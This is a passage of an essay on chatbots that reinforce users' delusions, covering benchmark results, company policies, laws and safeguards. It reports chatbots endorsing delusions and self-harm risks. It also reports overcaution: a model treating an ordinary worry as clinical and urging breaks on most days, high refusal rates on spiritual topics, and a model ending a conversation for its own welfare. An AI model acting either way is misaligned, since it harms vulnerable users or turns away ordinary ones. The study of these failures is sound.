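In *DelusionEval*, Jared Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from the real chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm. They had other models write the chatbot's replies, then used a language model to judge each reply for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, and relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings.

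| Source of the replies | Delusional behaviour | Relational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The figures for the original chatbots are high partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which something had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but progress was not steady, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had scored 32.3% for delusional behaviour. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the story.

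With 350 extra messages of earlier conversation, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded better when they read more of Lee's history. One possible reason is that Lee's conversation became plainly delusional within 50 turns, while real conversations may contain fewer clear warnings among many more ordinary messages. Lee is also a single invented case, so the evidence from real users deserves more weight.

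### What companies and lawmakers require

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to cover delusions and mania. The new rule is close to non-collusive empathy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, summarised it as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs.

OpenAI also published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges his fear, then says that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers stress as an explanation, describes a grounding exercise and suggests contacting a friend or professional. Much of this fits all three theories. A terrified person may need a clear answer, but the chatbot flatly denies the belief and never asks the user what might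 count against it. It ends by asking which part frightens him most, which could keep his attention on the threat.

According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's own rules in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians also found 39% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o. The 92% comes from automated scoring against those rules, so it does not measure whether users' delusions improved.

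Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.5 also measured how much the model encouraged delusions. Nicholls and colleagues report that the company found a marked improvement over the previous generation.

California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots both address suicide, but neither requires a procedure for delusions. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires them to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. New York has a similar rule on suicide and requires regular reminders that the user is not talking to a human. Those reminders would do little for someone whose delusion is about something other than the chatbot, such as cars.

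Prosecutors and courts are also putting pressure on companies. Moore and colleagues note that 42 US states have demanded safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs", though these demands are not statutes. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Judges may therefore decide what companies owe deluded users before legislators do.

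### Limits on sessions and memory

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends prompting very intensive chatbot users to take a break and go to bed. The aberrant salience theory gives the strongest reason for doing this, especially at night. Under predictive processing, a break also means the user has fewer replies to count as evidence. Under two-factor theory, a break helps only if the user encounters evidence against the belief and can take it in.

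Shorter conversations might improve the chatbot's replies too, since it tends to keep endorsing ideas it has already endorsed. But a user who feels close to an answer can switch to another chatbot, and a sudden cut-off could leave them alone at a bad moment. At the end of the 30-day script, Claude Opus 4.1 closed the conversation instead of answering the last message, using a feature that Anthropic had introduced for the model's welfare, not the user's.

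Limiting memory involves a similar trade-off, because a fresh conversation removes both the shared story and the warning signs that helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 respond well to Lee. It would be better to keep the warning signs and drop the story. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a version of this called safety summaries, short factual notes that carry signs of risk into later conversations for a limited time. In the company's tests across several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

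The summaries do not yet cover delusions. A suitable note about the man with the number plates might record that he had slept badly and had mentioned the plates on three nights, without repeating what he thought they meant. But a mistaken note could lead the chatbot to treat a healthy user as ill for weeks.

### Human help and advance statements

All three theories support putting the man in touch with other people, who can question the idea, notice that he is not sleeping and give him an independent opinion. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, recommend encouraging users to contact people they trust and, in products designed for clinical care, passing worrying conversations to trained staff. Passing on conversations would be much harder for a general chatbot, because most of the users it flagged would be well.

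A referral also has to suit the delusion. If the man thinks his brother is behind the number plates, advice to ring his family could frighten him, so the chatbot should ask whom he trusts. The chatbot can make the first contact easier too. When Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined and instead drafted one telling them that his thoughts had been frightening and that he needed support.

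Someone who has been ill before could decide in advance how the chatbot should respond. In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues propose digital advance statements, which patients write while they are well. Ms. A, for example, might write that if she has not slept, her chatbot should stop discussing her brother, remind her of her time in hospital and suggest that she ring her psychiatrist.

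Each theory gives a reason to expect this to help. Ms. A would have written the statement when she was better able to evaluate her beliefs. It could catch an old idea returning before the idea regained its force, and she might trust her own earlier words more than a warning from a company. Because she had asked for the intervention, it would also raise fewer consent problems than secret screening.

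Mark de Jong and colleagues pooled four trials from ordinary psychiatric care in 2016 and found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by about 23%. But those statements guided doctors and nurses, who could use their judgement. A chatbot might apply one too literally, and a user who was becoming ill could delete it. Advance statements also cannot help people in a first episode, who made up most of the cases at Vanderbilt, because they have no earlier illness to plan from.

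### The costs of overcorrection

A chatbot can also be too quick to treat worries as illness. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days, and it treated his worries as a clinical matter on day 3. That day, he had written only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. Many healthy people could have sent that message, and companies do track their users. Sterna and colleagues point out that people with brief odd experiences often need reassurance that these are common, and that people who do need treatment may first need help to want it.

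In *DelusionEval*, models refused to answer 5.4% of the time overall, but 18.4% of the time in tests on metaphysical themes. Those conversations came from people who had been harmed, so some refusals were probably justified. If chatbots were as cautious with everyone, they would often turn away people with ordinary religious or spiritual questions, some of whom might then move to a chatbot that agrees with everything.

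The most serious mistake would be to dismiss a real threat. A woman who writes that she sees the same number plate outside her house every night may have a stalker, and a reply about stress and sleep could put her in danger. The chatbot should first ask whether she keeps seeing one car or finds meanings in the plates of many cars. If it is one car, the chatbot should suggest that she write down the dates and times, tell someone she trusts and consider calling the police.
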